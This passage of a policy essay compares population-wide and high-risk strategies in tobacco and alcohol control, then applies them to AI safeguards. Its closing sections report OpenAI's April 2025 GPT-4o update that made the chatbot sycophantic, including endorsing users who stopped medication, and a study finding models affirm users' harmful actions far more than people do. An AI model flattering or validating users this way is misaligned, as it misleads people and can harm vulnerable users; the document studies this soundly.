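The researchers took these figures from earlier work rather than measuring them in the four states, so the table shows what specialists assume. The literature is less settled than the table suggests. *Public finances and tobacco taxation with product variety* gives a range of −0.25 to −0.50 for rich countries and −0.50 to −1.00 for developing ones. It cites studies in which teenagers were more than three times as sensitive to price as adults, and others that do not fully agree.

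Researchers also disagree about who responds to cigarette taxes. Most economists accept that taxes reduce the number of cigarettes sold, but *Cigarette Taxes and Smoking Participation*, a Canadian study, calls the evidence mixed on whether they change the number of people who smoke. It adds that a smoker with a severe self-control problem may pay the higher tax and smoke just as much. If that is common, a tax shifts most of the curve but leaves part of the tail where it was.

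### Smoke-free laws and advertising bans

Smoke-free laws and advertising bans have no equivalent of price elasticity, and WHO mostly tracks their coverage. Global Issues' *Global Tobacco Control Efforts Protect up to 6.1 Billion People* (2025) reports that 79 countries have comprehensive smoke-free laws, which cover at least a third of the world's people. PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* reports that 68 countries, with over 25% of the world's population, have best-practice advertising bans.

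These are counts of laws, and it is hard to estimate from them how many people stopped smoking. A country that bans smoking in bars has often raised taxes and run a campaign in the same few years, so a fall in smoking could be due to any of them. In the United States, 66.5% of adults who had ever smoked had quit by 2021, according to the CDC, the national public health agency, but this figure cannot be divided between taxes, laws, treatment and changing attitudes. Advertising bans are especially hard to assess because they probably matter most for people who have not started smoking, and their effect on disease would take decades to appear.

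Smoke-free laws would be worth having even if no smoker quit. Second-hand smoke kills an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 million people a year, and many of the people these laws protect have never smoked. AI safeguards against misuse similarly protect people who may never have used the product.

### Help for one smoker at a time

The cheapest individual measure is brief advice from a doctor. The Cochrane review *Does advice from doctors encourage people who smoke to quit* combined 17 trials that compared brief advice with no advice or usual care. Smokers who got the advice were 1.66 times as likely to have quit at least six months later. Only 2 to 3% of smokers quit without help, so this amounts to 1 to 3 extra quitters for every 100 people advised. More intensive advice worked slightly better. Rose saw doctors get discouraged when only 5 or 10% of their patients quit, and brief advice alone usually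 does no better.

Telephone quitlines offer counselling, usually over several calls. In trials among smokers who had contacted a helpline, those who got several calls from a counsellor were about 1.4 times as likely to quit as those who got a single short call or self-help materials. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Quitlines Increase Tobacco Cessation* (2026) reports that American quitlines served more than 500,000 people in 2023–24 and helped an estimated 175,000 to quit, or 35%. But that figure has no control group, and people who call a quitline are more determined to quit than the average smoker, so some of the 175,000 would have quit anyway.

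Drugs have the best evidence. In *Pharmacological and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults*, Lindson, Theodoulou and colleagues (2023) combined 319 randomised trials, which had 157,179 participants in total, and estimated how many people in 100 would still not be smoking after six months or more.

| Treatment | Quitters per 100 people |
|---|---|
| No drug or e-cigarette | 6 |
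| Nicotine patch | 8 |
| Nicotine gum or another fast-acting form | 9 |
| Bupropion (an antidepressant) | 9 |
| Cytisine (a plant-derived drug that acts on nicotine receptors) | 13 |
| Varenicline (a drug that works in a similar way) | 14 |
| Nicotine e-cigarette | 14 |

Drug, e-cigarette or tobacco companies funded 118 of these trials, but the conclusions held after the researchers removed the trials at high risk of bias. Adding counselling helps too. The Finnish clinical guideline service Käypä hoito cites a review of 19,488 smokers in which 15.2% of those given both medication and counselling quit for six months, compared with 8.6% of those given brief advice or usual care.

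The figure for e-cigarettes may be a little high. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, updated in August 2026 with 80 studies, puts it at 8 to 10 quitters per 100, compared with 6 for nicotine replacement such as patches and 5 for counselling alone or no support. Cochrane is confident that e-cigarettes work better than nicotine replacement, but less sure how much better they work than no support, because people in the trials comparing them with no support knew which treatment they were getting. It is also unclear how much the nicotine contributes. *E-cigarettes for Smoking Cessation*, a commentary on the recent E3 trial, reports similar quit rates with nicotine and nicotine-free e-cigarettes, although participants in every group also got nicotine from other sources.

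The main weakness of all these treatments is that few smokers use them. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues) uses a national survey to describe the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022. About 68% wanted to quit, 53.3% had tried in the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. Of those who tried, 38.3% used medication or counselling. Only 9.6% took varenicline, one of the most effective drugs, and 3.7% used a quitline. Half of the smokers who had seen a health professional in the past year had been advised to quit.

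State quitlines reached just 0.90% of American smokers in the 2024 financial year, according to a survey summary by Gromov (2025) in *NAQC Webinar on May 15*. (NAQC is the quitlines' own association.) PAHO reports that only a third of people worldwide have access to quitting services whose cost is covered.

### A million smokers, two ways

How would a price rise compare with an offer of treatment? Take a million American adults who smoke and behave like those in VanFrank's survey. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

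- The price of cigarettes rises by 10%, the elasticity is −0.4, and half of the fall in smoking comes from quitting. So 2% of smokers quit.
- In a year, 533,000 of the million try to quit, and 38.3% of those already use treatment. That leaves about 329,000 who try without any.
- A new programme persuades a third of these, about 110,000 people, to accept treatment. This is a guess, and a generous one given how few people quitlines reach.
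- Treatment works as well as it does in the trials, so varenicline adds 8 quitters per 100 users and a nicotine patch adds 2.

| Measure | People it reaches | Extra quitters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% price rise | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| State quitlines at their present reach | 9,000 | 3,150 at most |
| Brief advice for everyone who saw a health professional and got none | about 384,000 | 3,800 to 11,500 |
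| Patches for a third of those who now try without treatment | about 110,000 | 2,200 |
| Varenicline for the same third | about 110,000 | 8,800 |
| Varenicline for everyone who now tries without treatment | about 329,000 | 26,300 |

The quitline figure is a maximum because it attributes every caller's quitting to the service. Among the measures that seem achievable, the price rise has the largest figure, more than twice that of the varenicline programme.

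The more general break-even rule from the previous section gives the same answer. Only smokers can quit, so *S* is 1. The price rise prevents *a* = 2% of smoking, and varenicline has an effect *e* of 8%, so a varenicline programme matches the price rise when it reaches a quarter of all smokers (0.02 ÷ 0.08). These would have to be in addition to the roughly 20% of smokers who already use some treatment each year. A programme using patches would have to reach every smoker.

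The estimate for the price rise is uncertain. An elasticity of −0.2 would produce 10,000 quitters, and −0.6 would produce 30,000. The number could be well below 10,000 if the doubts about whether taxes reduce the number of smokers are right. Raising the price by 10% also requires a larger rise in tax, because tax is only part of the price. If tax makes up half the price, it has to rise by 20%, and manufacturers have to pass on the full increase. But the table leaves out the cigarettes given up by people who smoke less without quitting, and the young people who never start. Including them would favour the price rise.

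Because a clinic can treat a new group of smokers every year, the varenicline programme would have produced more quitters in total than a one-off price rise by its third year, if it kept producing 8,800 annually and the price rise had no further effect. However, at the $325 per person that American quitlines have spent on average since 2004, treating 110,000 people would cost about $36 million a year, or roughly $4,000 per extra quitter. A tax rise costs the government little and usually brings in money. Taxes and treatment also complement each other, since a smoker who decides to quit because of the price is more likely to succeed with a drug.

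### How long the effects last

A tobacco tax needs regular increases to keep working, because what matters to smokers is the price of cigarettes relative to income, which economists call affordability. Nargis, Stoklosa and colleagues (2020), in *Price, Income, and Affordability as the Determinants of Tobacco Consumption*, studied price and affordability in 169 countries between 2007 and 2016, and treat income as the other main influence on demand. If a government raises the price by 10%, and the price then stays fixed while wages and other prices rise by 3% a year, cigarettes will be as affordable as before in a little over three years. PAHO reports that 134 countries have failed to make cigarettes less affordable, and that only three have raised their taxes to the best-practice level since 2022.

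Manufacturers can also weaken a tax by selling cheaper brands, or by raising prices less on the cheap ones, so that smokers who would otherwise quit switch to those brands instead. *Equity implications of tobacco taxation* points out that a uniform tax per pack narrows the price gap between cheap and expensive brands, which leaves less reason to switch. It also cites studies in which higher taxes still reduced smoking where cheaper cigarettes were available. Good tax design can therefore slow the decline in a tax's effect, and raising the tax automatically with incomes could prevent most of the remaining decline.

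Smoke-free laws probably stay effective longer than tobacco taxes for the same effort. Inflation does not erode them, and once people expect clean air in a restaurant, other customers object to smoking without an inspector having to step in. Rose hoped for this kind of change in norms. This explanation is plausible, but no estimate of the effect is comparable to those for price.

The effect of individual treatment fades, partly because many people who quit start smoking again. Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, report that almost half of those who try to quit without support do not last a week, and fewer than 5% are still not smoking a year later. Drugs improve those odds, but *Duration of the effectiveness of nicotine electronic cigarettes on smoking cessation* describes their success in everyday use as limited, with many long-term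 relapses. In that review of randomised trials, e-cigarettes still did better than nicotine replacement at the end of follow-up, which had to last at least six months. Most of the trials in the table above followed people for only six to twelve months, so some of their quitters will have relapsed since. Still, although most smokers need several attempts to quit, two-thirds of Americans who ever smoked eventually stopped.

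The service itself can also become unavailable. Pfizer's 2021 recall of varenicline because of an impurity caused a worldwide shortage, and VanFrank and colleagues say that recalls and shortages contributed to a fall in prescriptions of quitting drugs. Quitlines depend on budgets that governments decide each year whether to renew.

### Banning sales to a generation

Several governments have tried to go beyond taxes and stop the next generation from buying tobacco at all. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to WHO's *the Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco, cigarette papers or herbal products for smoking to people born in 2009 or later, however old they become. NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated November 2026) adds that adults will commit an offence if they buy these products for someone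 in that group.

The minimum age will in effect rise by one year every year. In 2027 the law will make no difference to most adults, but by the start of 2037 it will cover everyone under 28. People who already smoke legally can continue, so Britain will still need taxes and treatment for decades. In Rose's terms the ban is aimed at incidence, because it is meant to prevent people from starting to smoke and does not help existing smokers.

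According to the University of Bath's *tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark tobacco and vapes act*, the Maldives enacted a similar policy in May 2025. New Zealand adopted one earlier, but a new coalition government repealed it in February 2024, before it took effect. It is therefore too early to say how well such bans reduce smoking. New Zealand's experience suggests that they are most vulnerable to repeal at the start, when no one has grown up under them and ending them changes nobody's daily life.

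### What carries over to AI models

No study has tested these lessons on AI, so what follows is inference from the tobacco evidence.

The lesson about reach probably applies best to AI. Varenicline more than doubles a smoker's chance of quitting, but fewer than one in ten of those who tried to quit took it. An AI safeguard that users have to find and switch on, or a helpline that someone in distress has to decide to contact, is likely to have low uptake too. A change to a hosted model reaches everyone who uses that version without any action on their part.

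Users may also switch to a laxer rival if one company makes its chatbot stricter, as smokers switch to a cheaper brand. Bernstein argues for rules that bind every maker of companion bots, and the logic is the same as for a uniform tobacco tax. Such rules would do little to control models whose weights anyone can download, much as a tax does little to control smuggled cigarettes.

E-cigarettes are a more hopeful comparison. Patches replace the nicotine, but e-cigarettes also preserve more of the other things smokers miss, such as having something to hold and feeling part of a group. A safeguard that only takes something away may lead users to switch to another AI model, so perhaps a model that flatters less will keep its users only if it remains as useful and pleasant as the one it replaces.

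The biggest difference between tobacco and AI models is that tobacco has no safe use worth preserving. Every cigarette not smoked is a gain, so even a crude measure like a tax works well. Reducing the use of AI models would also reduce the help people get with code, schoolwork and medical questions. Raising the price would mostly remove the conversations people value least, and there is no reason to think these are the dangerous ones. Someone whose delusion a chatbot keeps confirming may be the last to stop using it. A generational ban would also take away useful help, so it would make sense only for an AI product that does young people little good. Age limits on companion bots come closest to such a ban, and their supporters and critics disagree partly about whether these bots benefit children.

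Tobacco control also deals mainly with one product, cigarettes, which do much the same harm wherever people smoke them. One tax can cover nearly all of them, and researchers can check whether a person has quit by measuring carbon monoxide in their breath. A single AI model may draft a contract, advise on a drug dose and play a character in a story within an hour, and a rule that suits one of these uses may work badly for another. There is also no comparably simple test for whether a model has misled someone.

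Tobacco is least useful as a guide to misuse. About two-thirds of American smokers want to quit, so doctor and patient share a goal, and the same may be true of a user in crisis who is offered help. But someone who wants a model's help with an attack does not want to be stopped, and will reword the request, open another account or try another model. When some smokers avoid a tobacco tax, it still works on the other smokers, but the few people who get around a misuse safeguard are often the ones it was meant to stop.

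## Alcohol: pricing for everyone or help for heavy drinkers

Nearly every smoker runs a serious risk, so tobacco researchers have had little reason to argue over which smokers suffer most of the harm. Most drinkers, by contrast, come to little harm, while a minority drink dangerously, and researchers have disagreed for forty years about how much of the total harm falls on each group. The alcohol industry has a stake in this dispute, because if a few problem drinkers suffer nearly all the harm, there is less reason to raise prices for everyone else.

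### Kreitman's claim

In *Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox* (1986), Norman Kreitman, a psychiatrist in Edinburgh, reported on two population surveys and a study of groups known for heavy drinking. People who drank more than the "safe limits" that experts recommended were at much higher risk than other drinkers but made up only a minority of the casualties, whether Kreitman set the limit by total consumption, by how often people drank or by the most they drank in a day. His "preventive paradox" therefore concerns how harm is divided among drinkers, whereas Rose's concerns how little each person gains.

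Kreitman also calculated that if every heavy drinker cut down to the safe limits, the gain would be the same as if everybody drank about 30% less. That comparison doesn't clearly favour either strategy, because no programme could bring every heavy drinker within the limits, and 30% is a very large fall for a tax to produce. If people drink 0.5% less for each 1% rise in price, prices would have to go up by about 60%.

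### Average intake or heavy sessions

Someone who drinks six pints of ordinary beer on Saturday and nothing else all week stays just within Britain's guideline of 14 units. On Kreitman's main measure this person is a moderate drinker, so a fall on the way home counts as harm to a moderate drinker.

Stockwell, Hawks and colleagues (1996) reanalysed Kreitman's data and added an Australian survey in *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems*. The paradox disappeared when they ranked people by how much they had drunk on the heaviest of the last four days, or on the day the harm occurred. Most of the harm came from heavy drinking sessions, many of them by people whose average intake was low or medium.

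Ole-Jørgen Skog, a Norwegian sociologist, replied that the paradox then returns in another form, because most people who have heavy sessions are moderate drinkers on average. *Revising the preventive paradox* (Gmel, Klingemann and colleagues, 2001) tested all three positions on 1,256 Swiss drinkers and found support for each. Moderate drinkers reported more problems in total than heavy drinkers, binge drinkers reported more than people who never binged, and most binge drinkers had a moderate average. Binge drinkers with a low average had about as many problems as those with a high average, and their problems were about as serious. Some of the harm light drinkers reported probably came from heavier drinking in the past, since about 40% of the moderate drinkers who reported harm but never binged had already changed their habits.

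A programme for people with a high average intake would therefore miss most of these problems, while a measure against drunkenness would reach them. *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland* (O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a survey of 4,338 drinkers. It defined a heavy session as at least 60 g of alcohol, or about three pints of beer.

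| Type of drinker | Share of drinkers | Share of reported harms |
|---|---|---|
| No heavy sessions in the past year | 31.0% | 13.9% |
| Heavy sessions less than monthly | 30.6% | 24.0% |
| Heavy sessions at least monthly | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| Dependent on alcohol | 6.9% | 27.4% |

Dependent drinkers reported about nine times as much harm per person as those who never drank heavily, but almost three-quarters of the harm happened to people who were not dependent. The survey asked about eight harms, including debts, fights, accidents and trouble at home, but did not cover liver disease or cancer.

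### Accidents or liver disease

A single evening of drinking can lead to an accident, but alcoholic liver disease usually takes years of heavy drinking. Skog made the more general point that the division of harm between heavy drinkers and everyone else depends on how steeply risk rises with intake. Suppose a tenth of drinkers consume half of all the alcohol, and so drink nine times as much as the others on average. If risk is proportional to intake, they suffer half of the harm. If risk rises with the square of intake, and everyone within a group drinks the same amount, each of them has 81 times the risk of the others, and together they suffer 90% of the harm.

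Sherk, Churchill and colleagues (2024), in *Distributions of alcohol use and alcohol-caused death and disability in Canada*, found something close to proportional risk for deaths of all kinds, including cancers and injuries. The top 10% of male drinkers consumed 45.9% of the alcohol that men drank and had 44.7% of the deaths. Other studies have put the share of the lighter-drinking majority anywhere from 38% to 93%:

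| Country | Harm | Lower-risk group | Group's share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Self-reported problems | Drinkers within the guidelines | 87% |
| Finland | Hospital admissions | Lighter-drinking 90% | 70% of men's, 60% of women's |
| Finland | Deaths | Lighter-drinking 90% | 64% of men's, 93% of women's |
| Canada | Deaths | Lighter-drinking 90% | 55% of men's, 53% of women's |
| Canada, earlier study | Deaths | The 88% of people within the guidelines | 38% |

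The Finnish figures come from *Alcohol and the preventive paradox* (Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä, 2007), which linked surveys to hospital and death registers to avoid relying on what drinkers reported. Its figure of 93% for women's deaths is probably unreliable, because a sample of 2,615 women would include few alcohol deaths.

The two Canadian rows differ partly because one study defined heavy drinkers as the top tenth and the other as everyone above the guidelines. The difference between the Swiss result and the earlier Canadian one is due more to which harm each study counted, although the countries and their guidelines also differ. Most social problems occurred among people who drank within the guidelines, while most deaths occurred among people who exceeded them.

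A country's drinking pattern also affects how widely the harm is spread, as Ingeborg Rossow and Anders Romelsjö argued in a 2006 paper. In Sweden and Norway, drinkers outside the top 10% had most of the social problems and symptoms of dependence. Fights and falls will be spread more widely where many moderate drinkers occasionally get drunk than where heavy drinkers do most of the getting drunk.

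### A price floor in Scotland

Scotland tried a measure that applies to every buyer but was meant to affect heavy drinkers most. Minimum unit pricing makes it illegal to sell alcohol below a set price per unit. A British unit is 10 ml, or 8 g, of pure alcohol. The Scottish Parliament passed the law in 2012, but a legal challenge delayed it until the UK Supreme Court upheld it in 2017. The minimum price took effect on 1 May 2018 at 50p a unit. A 70 cl bottle of vodka at 40% strength contains 28 units, so no shop could sell it for less than £14. According to *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol*, the minimum price was expected to affect 47% of the alcohol sold in Scottish shops. Pubs already charged far more than the minimum, so it made little difference to them.

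A retailer can absorb a tax rise and keep selling a brand cheaply, but it cannot legally sell below a minimum price. However, the extra money from a minimum price goes to shops and producers, not the government.

The main evaluation, *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023), tracked monthly deaths and hospital admissions from conditions caused entirely by alcohol, such as alcoholic liver disease, from 2012 until 32 months after Scotland's price floor began. It used figures from England, which had no floor, to estimate what would have happened in Scotland without one. Deaths were 13.4% lower than expected (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 18.4%), or about 156 fewer a year. Admissions were 4.1% lower than expected, but this difference was not statistically significant.

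The estimated reduction in deaths stayed between 11.6 and 13.8% when the researchers left out the pandemic, used only northern England for comparison or changed the statistical model. When they tested a false start date six months before the price floor began, the effect almost vanished, as it should if the floor was the cause. The result for admissions was much less consistent, ranging from a 6.0% fall to a 2.9% rise depending on the comparison. The Scottish Government funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for its public health agency.

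Deaths fell by 17.5% to 33.6% in each of the four most deprived tenths of the country and did not clearly change in the other six. This pattern is unusual for a population strategy, which critics often expect to help better-off people first.

The effect on dependent drinkers is the hardest to assess. Deaths from alcohol dependence fell by 23%, but hospital admissions for it rose by 7.2%. Wyper and colleagues suggest that people who would otherwise have died survived and needed care. The price floor may also have harmed some dependent drinkers. Deaths and admissions from acute causes such as alcohol poisoning seemed to rise, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. These causes account for only about 5% of alcohol-specific deaths. Some people may have spent less on food to pay for drink, and others may have switched from cider to spirits, which would get them drunk faster.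 Both explanations suggest that a price floor needs treatment services alongside it.

### Why the floor acts mostly on the heaviest drinkers

Alcohol sales fell by about 3% after the price floor began, while deaths fell by 13%. Deaths fell more than sales mainly because the households that had bought the most alcohol cut their purchases most, and because the risk of many diseases rises so steeply with intake that a heavy drinker gains more than a moderate one from giving up the same number of drinks.

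Heavy drinkers cut back more because they buy more of the cheapest alcohol. Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*, estimated what different groups in Scotland were buying under the 50p floor. "Harmful" drinkers there are women who drink more than 35 units a week and men who drink more than 50, and "moderate" drinkers have under 14. Multiplying each group's size by its purchases gives these shares:

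| Group | Share of drinkers | Units per drinker per week | Share of all units | Share of units costing 50p to 60p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 71.4% | 4.8 | 29% | 18% |
| Hazardous | 24.6% | 24.5 | 50% | 52% |
| Harmful | 4.0% | 63.9 | 21% | 29% |

A moderate drinker buys about 1.3 of these cheap units a week, and a harmful drinker about 37. If each unit cost 50p, raising the floor to 65p would cost the moderate drinker about 20p more a week and the harmful drinker about £5.60 more, assuming neither changed what they bought. A flat tax on every unit would also fall heavily on harmful drinkers because they drink so much, but moderate drinkers would bear a larger share of the cost than under a floor.

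The price floor counts as a population strategy under the test used earlier for AI safeguards, since it involves no judgement about who the buyer is. Yet it largely affects the heavy drinkers a high-risk programme would target. *Connecting Methods to Policy*, a recent review of alcohol research, accordingly describes minimum unit pricing as a targeted strategy for heavy drinkers. The floor also avoids screening errors, because nobody has to identify these people.

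A minimum price for alcohol does little about heavy drinkers who buy expensive wine, and there was some doubt about whether the most dependent drinkers cut down. Holmes and colleagues think these drinkers probably did, since deaths from dependence and liver disease could hardly have fallen so quickly otherwise.

### Since the 2024 increase

Scotland raised its minimum price for a unit of alcohol to 65p on 30 September 2024. In 2025, the first full year at the new price, 1,152 people died of alcohol-specific causes, 3% fewer than in 2024, according to National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol-specific deaths 2025* (2026). The death rate fell from 20.9 to 20.2 per 100,000, a change that was not statistically significant. Deaths fell among men and rose among women, and the rate was still 4.8 times as high in the most deprived areas as in the least deprived.

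There was little reason to expect a large fall. Holmes and colleagues estimated that raising the floor from 50p to 65p would prevent 2,578 deaths wholly caused by alcohol over 20 years, but they assumed that the rise happened in 2019 and that the floor then kept pace with inflation. By the end of 2024, 63p was worth what 50p had been in 2018, so the actual increase mostly restored a floor that had fallen to about 40p in 2018 money. In the same model, the difference between a 40p and a 50p floor is 820 deaths over 20 years, or about 41 a year. This is probably a better guide to the effect of the increase, and it would be hard to detect in one year's figures. It also depends on how strongly drinkers respond to price, and with an older set of estimates of that response, the modelled effect of 65p on deaths from all causes was 63% smaller.

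Comparisons with the rest of Britain are mixed. Colin Angus, one of the researchers on the Holmes model, reports in *Worrying signs in the latest alcohol deaths figures for England & Wales* (Institute of Alcohol Studies, 2026) that Scotland's alcohol death rate in 2025 was 9.2% above its level in the year before the pandemic, compared with 28.5% for England and Wales. But Wales has had a price floor since 2020, and its death rate, once similar to England's, was almost a third higher in 2025. Without a controlled study of Wales, it is impossible to say whether its floor failed or deaths would have risen more without it.

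The English figures also raise a problem for population strategies in general. Skog argued that a society's drinkers tend to change their habits together, so heavy drinking falls when average consumption does. Sales of alcohol in the UK have dropped steadily since late 2021, yet deaths in England and Wales rose by 1.2% in 2025. Angus thinks the most likely explanation is polarisation, with lighter drinkers cutting down or stopping while heavier drinkers do not. Some of these deaths may also reflect damage from drinking during the pandemic. If polarisation is the main cause, a campaign that persuades the average person to drink less could prevent few deaths.

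### Advice for heavy drinkers

The main alternative to pricing is for a doctor or nurse to ask patients about their drinking, usually with a short questionnaire, and spend 5 to 20 minutes advising those who score highly. The evidence that this can work is fairly good. The Cochrane review *Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations* (Kaner, Beyer and colleagues, 2018) combined 34 trials with about 15,000 participants for its main result. After a year, people who had received brief advice were drinking 20 g of alcohol (about two and a half British units) a week less than people who had received little or none. Longer counselling added little. The estimated effect has shrunk from 38 g in the review's 2007 edition as trials have accumulated.

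The SIPS trials tested the approach under ordinary conditions in England. In the general practice trial, researchers randomly assigned whole practices to give patients one of three kinds of help: a leaflet with brief feedback on the patient's score, the same plus five minutes of structured advice, or both plus 20 minutes of counselling. All 756 patients had screened positive for drinking too much. Six months later, the proportion who no longer scored as risky drinkers was no higher in the groups that got more help. Trials in emergency departments and probation offices had a similar result on that measure. Every group in SIPS got some help, so the leaflet and the screening questions may have done some good. But the results give little reason to think that longer conversations are worth the extra staff time.

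Few patients who drink too much get even brief advice about it. Brown, West and colleagues (2016) surveyed adults in England who had visited their general practice in the past year. About half of the smokers remembered getting advice on smoking, but only about 6.5% of the people who drank too much remembered getting advice on alcohol.

The Scottish drinking figures allow a rough comparison between brief advice and the price floor. Hazardous and harmful drinkers together make up 28.6% of drinkers and average about 30 units a week. If 6.5% of them receive brief advice and each then drinks 2.5 fewer units a week, total consumption falls by about 0.4%. The price floor reduced sales by about 3%. To match that, advice would have to reach half of all hazardous and harmful drinkers every year, even if it always worked as well as in the trials. Unlike the price floor, though, advice can reach heavy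 drinkers who never buy cheap alcohol.

### Inflation, repeal and a tax cut in Finland

Inflation erodes a price floor just as it erodes a tobacco tax. Scotland's floor lost about a fifth of its value in its first six years. When the 65p floor began, it was only about 3% above the original level in real terms, so a single year of 3% inflation would cancel the increase. The loss can be much larger over longer periods, as with US alcohol taxes, whose real value has fallen by about 70% since the 1930s.

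Holmes and colleagues recommend that the law require the minimum price of alcohol to rise each year with inflation, with a wider review every few years. A government could still cancel a rise, but it would have to act to do so, whereas at present inflation erodes the minimum price if ministers do nothing. No country has committed to this. In Scotland, Alcohol Focus Scotland's *Leading health organisations demand urgent action on alcohol deaths* reports that more than 20 organisations have asked for automatic increases. A minimum price can also be repealed. Australia's Northern Territory adopted one in 2018 and abolished it in March 2025 after a change of government.

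Finland provides the best evidence of what happens when a government lets alcohol prices fall. In 2004, limits on how much alcohol travellers could bring home from other European Union countries ended, and neighbouring Estonia, where alcohol was much cheaper, was about to join the EU. To stop Finns from buying their alcohol there, the government cut alcohol taxes by about a third on 1 March. Consumption rose by about 10% that year.

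Herttua, Mäkelä and Martikainen (2008), in *Changes in alcohol-related mortality and its socioeconomic differences after a large reduction in alcohol prices*, compared deaths before and after the cut. Alcohol-related mortality rose by 16% among men and 31% among women, and chronic conditions, mainly liver disease, accounted for 82% of the increase. Among people aged 30 to 59, the rise was largest for those who were unemployed, had retired early or had little education. People with jobs and people under 35 had no increase in the two years after the cut. Alcohol became cheaper for everyone, but the extra deaths were concentrated in much the same groups that Scotland's minimum price later helped. The rapid rise also suggests that years of high prices had not created habits strong enough to protect people once prices fell. Finland began raising its alcohol taxes again in 2008.

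### Rules for everyone that act on the riskiest use

These studies concern alcohol, so applying them to AI models is an inference. Their most useful idea is that a rule for everyone can be designed to act mainly where risk is highest. A price floor does this by restricting cheap alcohol, which heavy drinkers depend on and moderate drinkers hardly buy. An AI developer could look for features that high-risk use depends on and ordinary use hardly needs. A default refusal to undress real people in photographs would work this way, as the figures on Grok showed. Training Claude to keep to an accurate answer when a user pushes back would change every copy of the model, but would matter most in conversations with pushback, where sycophancy is twice as common.

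The dispute over heavy sessions suggests looking at conversations as well as people. If someone's use is ordinary for months and then goes badly wrong over one long night, a system that ranks accounts by average use or average risk will miss it, just as an average of 14 units hides six pints on Saturday. A safeguard that applies to any very long or escalating conversation would be more likely to catch it. Polarisation is another reason to be cautious about averages. A model's overall rate of harmful answers could fall because ordinary conversations improved, while the few conversations that end in a crisis stayed as bad as before. A developer would notice this only if it measured those conversations separately.

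Evidence from dependent drinkers suggests that strict limits can hurt the people they are meant to protect. A limit on companion bots would most affect the users who rely on them most, and some might switch to a worse product, much as some drinkers seem to have switched from cider to spirits. Scotland could keep its minimum alcohol price partly because few people live close enough to the English border to shop easily on the other side. Finland cut its alcohol taxes because Estonia was a short ferry ride away. Most AI users could switch to a rival model more easily than Finns could shop in Estonia.

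## Safeguards that change an AI model for every user

A developer that hosts its own model can lower the risk for all its users by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to behave differently, running a classifier on every request, or adding notices and reminders to the conversation. None of these methods requires the developer to judge who the user is, but each can have drawbacks for ordinary users.

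### How training sets the default

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from a late stage of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that can already produce text and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects the answers every user gets.

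The drawbacks for ordinary users are hard to see because nothing shows when the safeguard is affecting a response. A model trained to be cautious may hedge more, sound blander or refuse a harmless request, and most users have no other version to compare it with.

### The April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the mixture of reward signals used to train GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the model became more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. It was meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and fresher data, and it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

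The new version of the chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Axios' *AI sycophancy* reports that Reddit users shared examples of the chatbot congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and the company's launch checks did not test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it. By Sunday it had enough evidence of the problem to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation,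 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In Rose's terms, the change in the training recipe was a cause of incidence, because it reached every user within two days while the user population stayed the same. The remedy was almost as quick, and much faster than tobacco or alcohol measures. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people were harmed in between.

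### How much ordinary models flatter

Models less extreme than the April version also flatter people. In the *Science* study *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers with human advisers. They counted how often answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, including only answers that took a side.

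On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be the average of the three results (48, 51 and 47 percentage points). It cannot be a ratio of the AI rate to the human rate, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.

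They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined a quarrel in which most people would think they were in the wrong, and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a flattering or a critical chatbot about a real quarrel of their own.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right, after flattery | Willingness to make amends, after flattery |
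|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

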